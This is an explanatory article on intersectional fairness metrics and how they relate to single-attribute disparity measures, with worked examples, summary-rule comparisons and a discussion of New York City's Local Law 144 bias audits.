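# Intersectional bias metrics and their relation to single-attribute disparity measures

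## Disparity by one attribute and by combinations of attributes

A disparity measure is a number that describes how differently a decision system treats demographic groups. Auditors apply such measures to systems that screen job applicants, approve loans, predict reoffending or generate text. The simplest measures compare the groups of a single attribute, such as women and men. Intersectional measures compare groups that combine attributes, so Black women, Black men, white women and white men are four separate groups. Most fairness measures use one attribute at a time, and recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026).

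### Base metrics and groups

Every disparity measure starts from a quantity that the auditor computes inside each group separately. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call this quantity the base metric. For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, three base metrics are common:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, such as an invitation to interview.
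- The error rate is the share of a group for whom the decision is wrong.
- The true positive rate is the share of a group's qualified members who receive the positive decision. It leaves the unqualified out of the count.

The choice of base metric matters a good deal, even on tiny data. *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, uses an example of 18 people in three groups. Computing all three base metrics for those people gives the following results.

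| Group | People | Selection rate | Error rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| b | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| c | 8 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Highest minus lowest | | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Groups b and c have the same selection rate, but the system is wrong almost twice as often about members of c as about members of b. Group a has the highest selection rate and also the highest error rate. A disparity is therefore always in a particular quantity, and each quantity misses some disparities. For example, a company can have equal selection rates while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. The true positive rate avoids that problem, but it depends on a record of who was qualified, and that record may reflect bias in earlier decisions.

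A marginal group is everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women or all Black people. The name comes from the margins of a table, where the row and column totals appear. An intersectional group, or cell, is everyone who shares a value on each of two or more attributes, such as Black women. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, define the disparity between two groups as the absolute difference in their base metrics. This difference is called marginal disparity when the groups are marginal groups of the same attribute, and intersectional disparity when they are cells.

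### No gap on either attribute, the largest possible gap between cells

Suppose 400 people apply for a loan: 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men. A classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man. It accepts every Black man and every white woman. The selection rates are:

| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Men | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
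| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The classifier accepts 100 of the 200 women and 100 of the 200 men, so the gender gap is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. The race gap is likewise 0. Between Black women and Black men, however, the gap is 1, the largest possible difference between two rates. The four race-gender groups form six pairs, four of which have a gap of 1. The other two pairs (Black women with white men, Black men with white women) have a gap of 0 because the classifier treats both groups in each pair alike. Neither gender nor race alone gives any information about a person's outcome, but together they determine it.

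The example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). Duong and Conrad work through the same pattern with old men and young women as the favoured groups. They get a score of 0 when they take the attributes separately and 1 when they combine them.

The choice of base metric also affects whether an audit finds the disparity. Suppose half the applicants in each cell are creditworthy. The true positive rate is then 0 for Black women and white men and 1 for the other two cells, but 0.5 for every marginal group, so comparing true positive rates by race or gender alone misses the disparity, as comparing selection rates does. The error rate is 0.5 in every cell, because the classifier is wrong about the half of the people it rejects who are creditworthy and the half of the people it accepts who are not. An auditor who compared error rates would therefore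 find no disparity even after splitting the applicants by both race and gender.

The exact zeros depend on the equal cell sizes. With 300 Black women and 100 people in each other cell, the classifier accepts 100 of 400 women and 100 of 200 men, a gender gap of 0.25. For any cell sizes, a marginal group's selection rate is the average of the rates in its cells, weighted by cell size. If all the cells have the same rate, all the marginal groups must have it too. The converse fails, since very different cell rates can average out to the same number. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, require a fairness definition to protect both the combined groups and the single-attribute ones. Under the ratio-based measure they propose, protecting the combined groups automatically protects the single-attribute groups.

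### Where the concern comes from

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised the "single-axis framework" of American antidiscrimination law, in which courts considered race and sex claims separately. In one of her examples, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system that laid off the most recent hires first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs. The court found no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate, because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against General Motors. It would not hear a claim on behalf of Black women specifically, and warned of new protected classes "governed only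 by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

Comparing rates by gender or race alone would reveal a disparity like the one in *DeGraffenreid*, but it reveals none in the loan table. If an employer with four equally sized applicant pools hires no Black women and hires everyone else at a rate r, women as a whole have a hiring rate of r/2 and men a rate of r. The gender gap is therefore r/2, and the race gap is the same. These marginal gaps understate the gap of r between Black women and everyone else, but they are not zero. The court based its reasoning on whether the company had hired women at all, which is a much weaker test than comparing rates.

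Crenshaw uses the same logic as the loan table in a footnote about white men who bring "reverse discrimination" suits. If courts made them argue race and sex separately, they could prove neither race discrimination, because white women do not suffer it, nor sex discrimination, because Black men do not. She found no case in which a court had rejected white men's claims on that ground.

Another of her cases, *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, shows a practical problem with the finer comparison. The court did not let a Black woman represent all women at the company, so she had to prove her claim with statistics on Black women alone. The numbers were so small that promoting two Black women to supervisory posts would have brought their share up to the expected level, and the court declined to infer discrimination from a shortfall of that size.

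Crenshaw also made a stronger claim, that the experience of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism. A large gap for Black women does not establish this kind of interaction between attributes, because two separate penalties can add up to a large gap. Rahul, Jalihal and Shukla (2026) audited 13 open language models in *LLM GerryMandering* and concluded that single-attribute effects alone can produce much of what audits report as intersectional bias, though their test still found some interactions.

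In machine learning, Kearns and colleagues named the averaging problem "fairness gerrymandering". A classifier looks fair on each attribute but badly violates the same standard on some combination of attributes. An invented table proves only that this can happen. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) used four real data sets to test whether it happens when nobody intends it. They trained classifiers under the requirement that false positive rates (the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive) be roughly equal across marginal groups, then searched the trained classifiers for badly treated subgroups. For comparison, they ran a second algorithm that applied the requirement directly to the subgroups.

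On three of the four data sets, the classifiers with only the marginal requirement had much more subgroup unfairness than those from the second algorithm. The exception was a set of law school records, where the marginal requirement alone was nearly enough to achieve subgroup fairness. The small number of protected attributes in those records, four, does not explain this on its own, because the census data had only three and the difference between the algorithms there was large. On every data set except one of student grades, reducing marginal unfairness also reduced subgroup unfairness, but by less.

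These results need some care, partly because the subgroups included any group that a weighted sum of the protected attributes can pick out, not just cells like "Black women". A larger collection of groups offers more chances to find a violation. On the other hand, the search was a heuristic that could miss the worst subgroup, so the unfairness it found is a lower bound. The classifiers were also trained to satisfy a marginal requirement, and such training may meet it by letting opposite gaps cancel. Nothing in the training of a system that hasn't been adjusted for fairness specifically favors this cancellation.

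In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) replaced identity words in existing sentences and checked whether a language model's output changed. GPT-3.5 classified the sentiment of one film review as negative. It kept that answer when "British" became "Pakistani", and again when "people" became "trans women", but switched to positive when both words changed together. Across 18 models, mostly of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation or older, neither replacement alone changed the output in 16.62% of the cases where replacing both words produced an error. The test concerns individual sentences, though, and a model's output could change on many of them without any average gap between groups.

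*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports averages for more recent models. On a test of gender bias in text continuation, one Gemini 3 model had a bias score of 0.576 when the test items did not specify race. The score fell to 0.507 when the items described white people and rose to 0.649 when they described Black people. The midpoint of these two scores is 0.578, close to the original score. The shifts do not always cancel, however. For one DeepSeek model in the same comparison, specifying either race raised the score by 0.036.

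### How the number of groups grows

Listing the base metric for every cell, or combination of attribute values, can reveal disparities that marginal comparison misses. This is easy with two binary attributes, but n binary attributes produce 2ⁿ cells, and G groups produce G(G − 1)/2 pairs to compare.

| Binary attributes | Marginal groups | Marginal gaps | Cells | Pairs of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
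| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 32 | 496 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 |

The table counts only groups defined by a value for every attribute. With race, gender and age as the three attributes, Black women of all ages are also a group of interest. If such partial combinations are included, n binary attributes define 3ⁿ − 1 groups, excluding the whole population, which gives 8 groups for two attributes and 26 for three.

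Real attributes often have more than two values, and the number of cells is the product of the number of values for each attribute. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a European example with three binary attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. This produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 cells, excluding age, and 3,357,936 pairs of cells. Many of the cells will contain few people or none, which causes a separate statistical problem.

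Three million gaps are too many for anyone to read, or to compare across systems. Lum and colleagues point out that a practitioner may have hundreds or thousands of candidate models, and has to judge which has the smallest disparities and whether any is acceptable. This requires a summary rule, a formula that turns many group values or gaps into one score, which they call a "meta-metric". Two examples are the maximum gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups, and the mean absolute difference, which averages the absolute gaps over all pairs of groups.

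One question is what we can conclude about a single system's intersectional disparity from its marginal disparities. The loan table shows that small marginal gaps do not guarantee small gaps between cells, but it leaves open whether marginal gaps set any limit at all, and what additional information would be enough to determine the intersectional score.

Marginal and intersectional measures can produce different rankings of systems from least to most unequal. For example, a second classifier might accept 60% of men and 50% of women, regardless of race. Compared with this classifier, the loan classifier has a smaller gender gap (0 against 0.1) but a much larger maximum gap between race-gender cells (1 against 0.1). Whether an auditor with only single-attribute results can still choose the right system depends on how often such reversals occur among real systems, which is an empirical question.

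## The mean absolute difference and other summaries of group gaps

For K groups with base metrics p₁, p₂, …, p_K, the formula for the mean absolute difference is:

D = (sum of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over all pairs of groups) / (K(K − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Two groups form only one pair, so D is the ordinary gap |p₁ − p₂|. The marginal disparity between women and men is therefore a mean absolute difference, and the intersectional version applies the same formula to all the cells. In the loan example, four of the six pairs have a gap of 1 and the other two have no gap, so D = 4/6, or about 0.67.

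The formula ignores which group has which rate. Another lender that accepts every man and rejects every woman would also have two cells with a rate of 0 and two with a rate of 1, so it would score 0.67 as well. Its gender gap would be 1, while the loan classifier's is 0. An intersectional score therefore measures how far apart the cells are without showing which attribute, if any, separates them.

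### How the formula weighs gaps

The mean absolute difference, D, gives the most weight to differences near the middle of the ranking. When K groups are ordered from the lowest rate to the highest, a step between neighbours with k groups below it and K − k above it adds to the gap of k(K − k) pairs. With four groups, the lowest step counts in 3 pairs, the middle step in 4 and the highest in 3. For rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the steps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so D = (3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1)/6 ≈ 0.217.

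The steps add up to the maximum gap, R, which limits the values that the mean absolute difference, D, can take. With four groups, D must lie between R/2 and 2R/3, so an auditor who knows the maximum gap can estimate D closely. The range widens as the number of groups, K, grows. Its lower limit is 2R/K, and its upper limit for an even number of groups is R × K/(2(K − 1)). With 32 groups, D can range from about 6% to 52% of the maximum gap.

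Averaging can hide a large gap that affects only one group. If an employer hires nobody from one cell and half the applicants from every other cell, the maximum gap is 0.5 for any number of cells. The mean absolute difference is 0.25 with four cells but only 0.03 with 32, because most pairs do not involve the excluded cell. Adding attributes to an audit can therefore leave the score almost unaffected by the treatment of one group.

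Economists use the same pairwise gaps in the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It adds up |pᵢ − pⱼ| over all K² ordered pairs, including each group paired with itself, and divides by 2K² times the average. Every real pair appears twice in that sum and the self-pairs add nothing, so if m is the plain average of the group rates:

Gini coefficient = D × (K − 1)/(2Km)

A common variant of the Gini coefficient also leaves the self-pairs out of the denominator, which gives D/(2m). The gap between two rates can never exceed their sum, so D can never exceed 2m. If an employer selects 2% of applicants on average across the groups, D is therefore at most 0.04. When everyone selected comes from the same group, D reaches that limit and the variant Gini coefficient is 1.

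### Ceilings and the number of groups

The loan classifier scores 0.67, the highest score possible with four cells, while a lender that accepts all men and no women has a gender score of 1. The scores differ because the measure's maximum depends on K, the number of groups compared.

For rates, the mean absolute difference across K groups is largest when half the groups have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 1. Then (K/2)² pairs have a gap of 1, and dividing by the total number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, gives a maximum of K/(2(K − 1)). If K is odd, the most even split possible gives a maximum of (K + 1)/(2K).

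The mean absolute difference has a different maximum when it is computed on shares of output, such as the share of an image generator's pictures that depict each of K groups. The shares add up to 1, so the mean is largest when one group has a share of 1 and the others have 0. That group then has a gap of 1 with each of the other K − 1 groups, and all other gaps are 0, so the maximum is (K − 1)/(K(K − 1)/2) = 2/K.

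| Groups | Ceiling for rates | Ceiling for shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

As the number of groups grows, the maximum possible score falls towards one half for rates but towards zero for shares. Comparing raw scores across different numbers of groups is therefore much more misleading for shares.

Suppose 50% of the people in a generator's images are white men, 30% white women, 15% Black men and 5% Black women. The six gaps between pairs of groups, in percentage points, are 20, 35, 45, 15, 25 and 10. Their average is 25, so the intersectional score is 0.25. The race score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6 and the gender score is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. By these raw scores, the generator looks most balanced on race and gender combined, although Black women appear a tenth as often as white men.

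Dividing each score by its maximum possible value puts all three on a scale from 0 to 1. The marginal scores stay at 0.6 and 0.3, and the intersectional score becomes 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For shares, this division gives the variant Gini coefficient, because the average share is always 1/K.

Scores with the same range can still have different expected values. If a generator's output is divided among K groups at random, with every possible division equally likely, the expected raw score is 1/K. Dividing by the ceiling makes it one half for any K, so the correction works well for shares. If each group's rate is instead an independent random number between 0 and 1, the expected raw score is one third for any K. Dividing by the ceiling makes the expected score rise with K, from 0.33 for two groups to 0.50 for four and 0.58 for eight. For rates, the corrected score therefore measures how close a system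 comes to the worst possible case, while the raw score measures the typical gap between two groups. An audit that compares a gender score with a gender-by-race score needs to state which of these two quantities it is comparing.

### Scores for image generators

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen and colleagues used the mean absolute difference for gender, race and their combination. They tested Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, with prompts for a photo of the face of a person in a given occupation. Classifiers assigned each face to one of two genders and one of four racial groups. The researchers generated 60 images per prompt to score gender, 80 to score race and 160 to score the eight combinations. For each prompt, they averaged the absolute differences in frequency over all pairs of groups, which is the formula for D applied to shares.

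The score is computed separately for each prompt, so opposite gaps don't cancel out. A generator that draws only women as nurses and only men as electricians scores 1 on both prompts. If equal numbers of images from the two prompts were pooled first, half would show women and half would show men, and the score would be 0.

Shen and colleagues then trained the generator towards equal representation of all eight gender-race groups and tested it on 50 occupations left out of training. The table gives their scores and the same scores divided by the ceilings.

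| | Gender | Race | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Original generator, raw | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Original generator, divided by ceiling | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After training, raw | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| After training, divided by ceiling | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

With the ceilings taken into account, the original generator is further from balance on race and on the combination than on gender, even though gender has the highest raw score and the combination the lowest. After training, the combination still has the lowest raw score but has the highest corrected one. Part of the remaining imbalance is sampling noise, since even a perfectly balanced generator would rarely divide 160 images evenly among eight groups. This doesn't undermine the paper's comparisons between training methods, because they compare scores for the same number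 of groups, where the ceiling cancels out.

The score also depends on how the groups are defined. Shen and colleagues merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one class because their classifiers had trouble telling some categories apart. A perfect race score therefore requires those three populations together to make up a quarter of the images, and Black people alone to make up another quarter.

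Some work on image generators uses a different measure with the same abbreviation, the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between each group's share and a target, usually the equal share 1/K. For shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5%, the distances from 25% are 25, 5, 10 and 20 points, so the mean absolute deviation is 0.15, while the mean absolute difference is 0.25. With two groups, the deviation is half the difference, so an 80–20 split has a deviation of 0.3 and a difference of 0.6.

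*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) scored five image generators on occupational prompts in English and German, using the mean absolute deviation from a uniform distribution. For gender, DALL-E 3 scored 0.195 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.381. The 0.381 is not directly comparable with Shen and colleagues' 0.67, which is a mean absolute difference. Both measures can be abbreviated "MAD", and confusing them would make the newer Stable Diffusion model look much better balanced. Under the usual formula for the deviation, 0.381 corresponds to a mean absolute difference of about 0.76, which is worse than 0.67. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, so this does not establish that the newer model is more biased.

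### Seven summaries of the same four rates

Averaging over pairs is only one way to summarise group values. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, break the construction of a summary rule into three choices:

- Comparison: the rule can compare every pair of groups, or compare each group with the average. Either way, it can take differences or ratios.
- Aggregation: the rule can keep the largest gap, add up the gaps, average them, or count how many exceed a threshold.
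- Weighting: the rule can treat all gaps alike or give some of them more influence, for example those that involve larger groups.

The mean absolute difference, D, is the unweighted average of the absolute differences between all pairs of groups. Monnier and colleagues list the sum of these differences, which is D times the number of pairs. The sum and the average rank systems identically when the number of groups is fixed, but the sum grows as groups are added.

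The example of an employer with 1,000 applicants shows how much the choices matter. It selects 20% of 100 Black women, 40% of 100 Black men, 50% of 400 white women and 60% of 400 white men. The overall selection rate is 50%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the employer halves every rate, for instance because it has half as many openings.

| Summary rule | Comparison | Aggregation | Weights | Score | All rates halved |
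|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | Pairs, difference | Average | None | 0.217 | 0.108 |
| Gini coefficient (variant) | Pairs, difference | Average, divided by 2m | None | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Maximum gap | Pairs, difference | Largest | None | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Minimum-to-maximum ratio | Pairs, ratio | Smallest | None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Differential fairness | Pairs, log of ratio | Largest | None | 1.10 | 1.10 |
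| Size-weighted subgroup unfairness | Each group with overall rate | Largest | Group size | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mean distance from overall rate | Each group with overall rate | Average | None | 0.125 | 0.063 |

A score of 1 means equality for the minimum-to-maximum ratio, and 0 means equality for all the others.

Halving the selection rates lowers the difference measures but leaves the ratio measures unchanged. White men are still three times as likely as Black women to be selected, but the number of rejected Black women who would have been selected at the white men's rate falls from 40 to 20. Both results are valid, but a highly selective employer will usually look better on difference measures than on ratio measures.

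Ratios also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. In the example, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.33 for acceptances (0.2/0.6) but 0.5 for rejections (0.4/0.8). Foulds and colleagues proposed a measure that covers every outcome, called differential fairness. It is the largest natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates, over all pairs of groups and all outcomes. Here acceptances give ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and rejections give ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, so the score is 1.10. If one group has a rate of 0 and another does not, as in the loan example, the score is infinite.

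Size-weighted subgroup unfairness, introduced by Kearns and colleagues, multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population and keeps the largest product. Black women are 30 points from the overall rate but make up a tenth of the applicants, which gives 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. White men are only 10 points away but make up four tenths, which gives 0.04, so they count as the most unequally treated cell. If the auditor also searches larger groups, as Kearns and colleagues do, Black applicants as a whole reach 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 too. The weights prevent a few people from determining the score, but they also make severe treatment of a small minority count for little.

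The overall rate is a debatable reference point because it depends mostly on the largest groups. In the example it is 0.5, while the plain average of the four cell rates is 0.425. Monnier and colleagues say they compare with the mean of the subgroups, but their formula uses the rate in the whole population. In the example, the mean distance is 0.125 from either reference point, but Black women's rate is 0.30 below the overall rate and 0.225 below the plain average.

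When the gaps are squared, comparing every pair of groups ranks systems the same way as comparing each group with the plain average, provided the systems have the same number of groups. This is because the sum of the squared gaps over all pairs equals K times the sum of the squared distances from the plain average, where K is the number of groups.

### Which patterns a summary penalises

The maximum gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Monnier and colleagues found that most work on intersectional fairness relies on worst-case measures such as this. They distinguish several patterns that can have the same extremes. One group may be isolated from the rest, the groups may form two blocks, or their rates may spread out gradually. The table below applies four summary rules to such patterns, each with a lowest rate of 0.1 and a highest rate of 0.9.

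| Pattern | Rates | Maximum gap | Mean absolute difference | Mean distance from plain average | Pairs with a gap above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated group | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 3 of 6 |
| Gradual spread | 0.1, 0.37, 0.63, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 6 of 6 |
| Two blocks | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 4 of 6 |

The mean absolute difference is better for the isolated group than for the gradual spread, while the mean distance from the average is better for the spread. Ranking experiments by Monnier and colleagues confirm that such disagreements also occur among trained models.

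Monnier and colleagues recommend the sum of pairwise gaps for catching a gradual spread, and suggest it for income data, where the concern is broad inequality. In the table, the sum does penalize a gradual spread more, relative to other patterns, than the distance from the average does, but it penalizes two blocks the most. An auditor who objects to any difference, however small, would do better to count the pairs whose gap exceeds a low threshold.

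Their suggestion for criminal justice is less convincing. When the main concern is that one group faces a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, they propose counting the pairs whose gap exceeds a high threshold. This count ignores how far each gap exceeds the threshold. In the isolated pattern, with a threshold of 0.5, the isolated group's rate could worsen from 0.1 to 0 and the count would stay at 3 of 6, although the maximum gap would increase.

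Analysts can choose weights according to which comparisons they think matter most. Monnier and colleagues mention giving small groups less weight because their rates are noisy, or more weight because they are vulnerable to discrimination. They also suggest giving more weight to pairs that differ on several attributes, such as young white men and older non-white women.

In the loan example, that last option lowers the weighted average from 0.67 to 4/8 = 0.5, because the two pairs that differ on both attributes have no gap and now count double. For the lender that accepts all men and no women, the same weights raise the score from 0.67 to 6/8 = 0.75. The two lenders now have different scores, but the disparity that marginal comparison misses gets the lower one.

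### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, sets out the method of calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

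Under the rule, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the group's "impact ratio". If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The auditor must produce separate tables for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. The lowest impact ratio in each table is the minimum-to-maximum ratio for those groups. The rule requires no single summary score and sets no minimum ratio.

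DCWP gives an invented example with about 2,600 applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.979 for sex, 0.84 for race and ethnicity, and 0.789 for combinations of the two. The 0.789 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate. Without the 17 women, the lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men. Federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so in this example a ratio falls below that mark only if the auditor includes Native American women.

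The example also contains an arithmetic error. The race table gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the combined table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, and the overall rate must lie between those two. The race table has 13 more Hispanic applicants and 32 more selections than the combined table. When calculated entirely from the combined table's counts, the mean absolute difference is 0.010 for sex, 0.035 for race and ethnicity, and 0.041 for the combinations. The lowest race ratio is still 0.84.

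The law remains in force in late 2026. DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* dates enforcement from 5 July 2023 and still directs employers to the 2021 law and the rule. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under DCWP's current commissioner, who has more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

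### Merging groups or outcomes

Auditors who find intersectional tables unwieldy sometimes merge categories until only two remain. The effect depends on which categories they merge and which summary rule they use.

A merged group's rate, like a marginal group's, is a weighted average of the rates inside it, so merging groups can reduce the maximum gap but never increase it. The mean absolute difference can rise or fall because merging also changes the number of pairs. The results for the employer with 1,000 applicants are as follows.

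| Groups in the comparison | Mean absolute difference | Divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All four cells | 0.217 | 0.325 |
| Black women and everyone else | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Black and white applicants | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| White men and everyone else | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Women and men | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Merging the four cells into Black and white applicants raises the raw score from 0.217 to 0.250, even though it hides the differences within each race. The corrected score falls from 0.325 to 0.250. When the score compares shares, merging can hide an imbalance completely. In the image example with shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5%, white men have half the images, so comparing them with everyone else gives a score of 0.

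A related problem is that merging outcomes can change disparity scores. For example, a university may want to predict whether students will drop out, remain enrolled or graduate, and an auditor may reduce these outcomes to "dropout" and "anything else". Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* by merging outcomes while keeping the demographic groups unchanged. Their full score is the largest gap between any two groups on any single outcome.

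On census data with three outcomes (low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income), the full score for the gap between the sexes in selection rates was 0.323. Comparing each outcome in turn with the other two gave scores of 0.049, 0.323 and 0.274, so an auditor who chose the first comparison would have missed most of the disparity. The three scores are linked because everyone receives exactly one prediction. If the classifier puts a larger share of women than of men into one category, it must put a smaller share of women into the other two combined, by the same amount. This is why the two smaller scores add up to the largest (0.049 + 0.274 = 0.323).

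For selection rates, merging outcomes after the model has made its predictions cannot raise the score, because the full score is the largest of the separate ones. Any error is therefore an understatement, and the experiment measures its size. On student records with four cells defined by gender and international status, the full score was 0.484 and the merged scores were 0.392, 0.266 and 0.414. Even the highest merged score can be below the full score because the results are averaged over ten splits of the data, and the outcome with the largest gap can differ between splits. Across all their measures, Grazioso and colleagues found understatements of up to about 0.4.

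Merging outcomes can also overstate a disparity when the base metric changes. On the same student records, the largest accuracy gap between the four cells was 0.243 for a model that predicted all three outcomes and 0.404 for a model that predicted only whether a student was still enrolled. About 18% of students were still enrolled. The second model correctly identified 42% of them and 92% of the other students, so its accuracy in each cell depended heavily on the cell's share of enrolled students.

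## Measures built from two single-attribute measures

Some measures of intersectional disparity start from the gaps on two single attributes, such as a gender gap and a race gap, instead of applying a summary rule to all the cells. The four main ways to build them are easy to confuse because they use the same gaps.

The employer with 1,000 applicants can illustrate all four. Its selection rates are 0.20 for Black women (BW), 0.40 for Black men (BM), 0.50 for white women (WW) and 0.60 for white men (WM). Each white cell is four times as large as each Black cell, and the marginal gaps are 0.12 for gender and 0.25 for race. The measures are:

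- Pooled marginal gap: the average, maximum or sum of the two marginal gaps. The average is (0.12 + 0.25)/2 = 0.185.
- Within-group gap: the gap on one attribute inside each group of the other. The race gap is WW − BW = 0.30 among women and WM − BM = 0.20 among men.
- Interaction contrast: one within-group gap minus the other, (WW − BW) − (WM − BM) = 0.10.
- Sensitivity score: the change in one attribute's imbalance when the other attribute is balanced. Women are 44% of the people selected, which is 0.06 away from an equal split. If Black and white people each made up half of those selected, with the same gender mix within each race as before, women would be 39%, or 0.106 away. The score is the distance before minus the distance after, 0.06 − 0.106 = −0.046, and the minus sign means that the gender balance gets worse.

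The table adds two cases. In one, the employer selects 30% of Black women and treats everyone else as before. The other is the loan classifier that accepts only Black men and white women.

| Measure | Employer | Black women at 30% | Loan classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of marginal gaps | 0.185 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Maximum of marginal gaps | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sum of marginal gaps | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0 |
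| Race gap among women | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Race gap among men | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1 |
| Interaction contrast | 0.10 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of gender balance to balancing race | −0.046 | −0.009 | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference between cells | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.67 |

The pooled gaps do not show any of the loan classifier's disparity. The interaction contrast is zero in the middle column, even though Black women are 30 points behind white men there.

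### Pooled marginal gaps

With two attributes, the sum of the marginal gaps is twice their average, so the sum and the average rank systems identically. The maximum depends only on the larger gap, so an employer with gaps of 0.25 and 0.12 gets the same score as one with two gaps of 0.25.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, compared a pooled measure with measures computed on cells. They studied medical models that predict which patients will become seriously ill without treatment. One of their base metrics is the false negative rate, here the share of patients who would become ill without treatment but whom the model labels low-risk. Hospital records do not show this rate directly, because treatment prevents some of the illnesses, so the researchers estimate it with methods from causal inference. They define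 four summaries:

- The marginal average is the average absolute gap over all pairs of groups that belong to the same attribute.
- The intersectional average is the mean absolute difference between cells.
- The intersectional maximum is the maximum gap between cells.
- The intersectional variance is the variance of the absolute gaps over all pairs of cells. It is high when some gaps are much larger than others.

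The simulation has two binary attributes, which form four cells. One cell contains 4% of the population and the other three contain 32% each. When the false negative rate rises only in the smallest cell, the marginal average changes much less than the intersectional average.

In the simulation, 40% of people in the smallest cell and in the two cells that share an attribute value with it would become ill without treatment. The smallest cell therefore supplies 0.04/(0.04 + 0.32) = 1/9 of the relevant patients in each of its two marginal groups. When its false negative rate rises by 0.10, each marginal group's rate rises by only 0.011, as do both marginal gaps and their average. The intersectional average rises by 0.05, because the smallest cell belongs to three of the six pairs of cells, and the maximum rises by 0.10.

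The change in the variance depends on the starting rates. The following table uses the simulation's group sizes and illness rates, but the false negative rates are invented. They are 0.25 in the best-treated cell and 0.30 in each of the two middle cells. In the smallest cell, the rate is first 0.35 and then 0.45.

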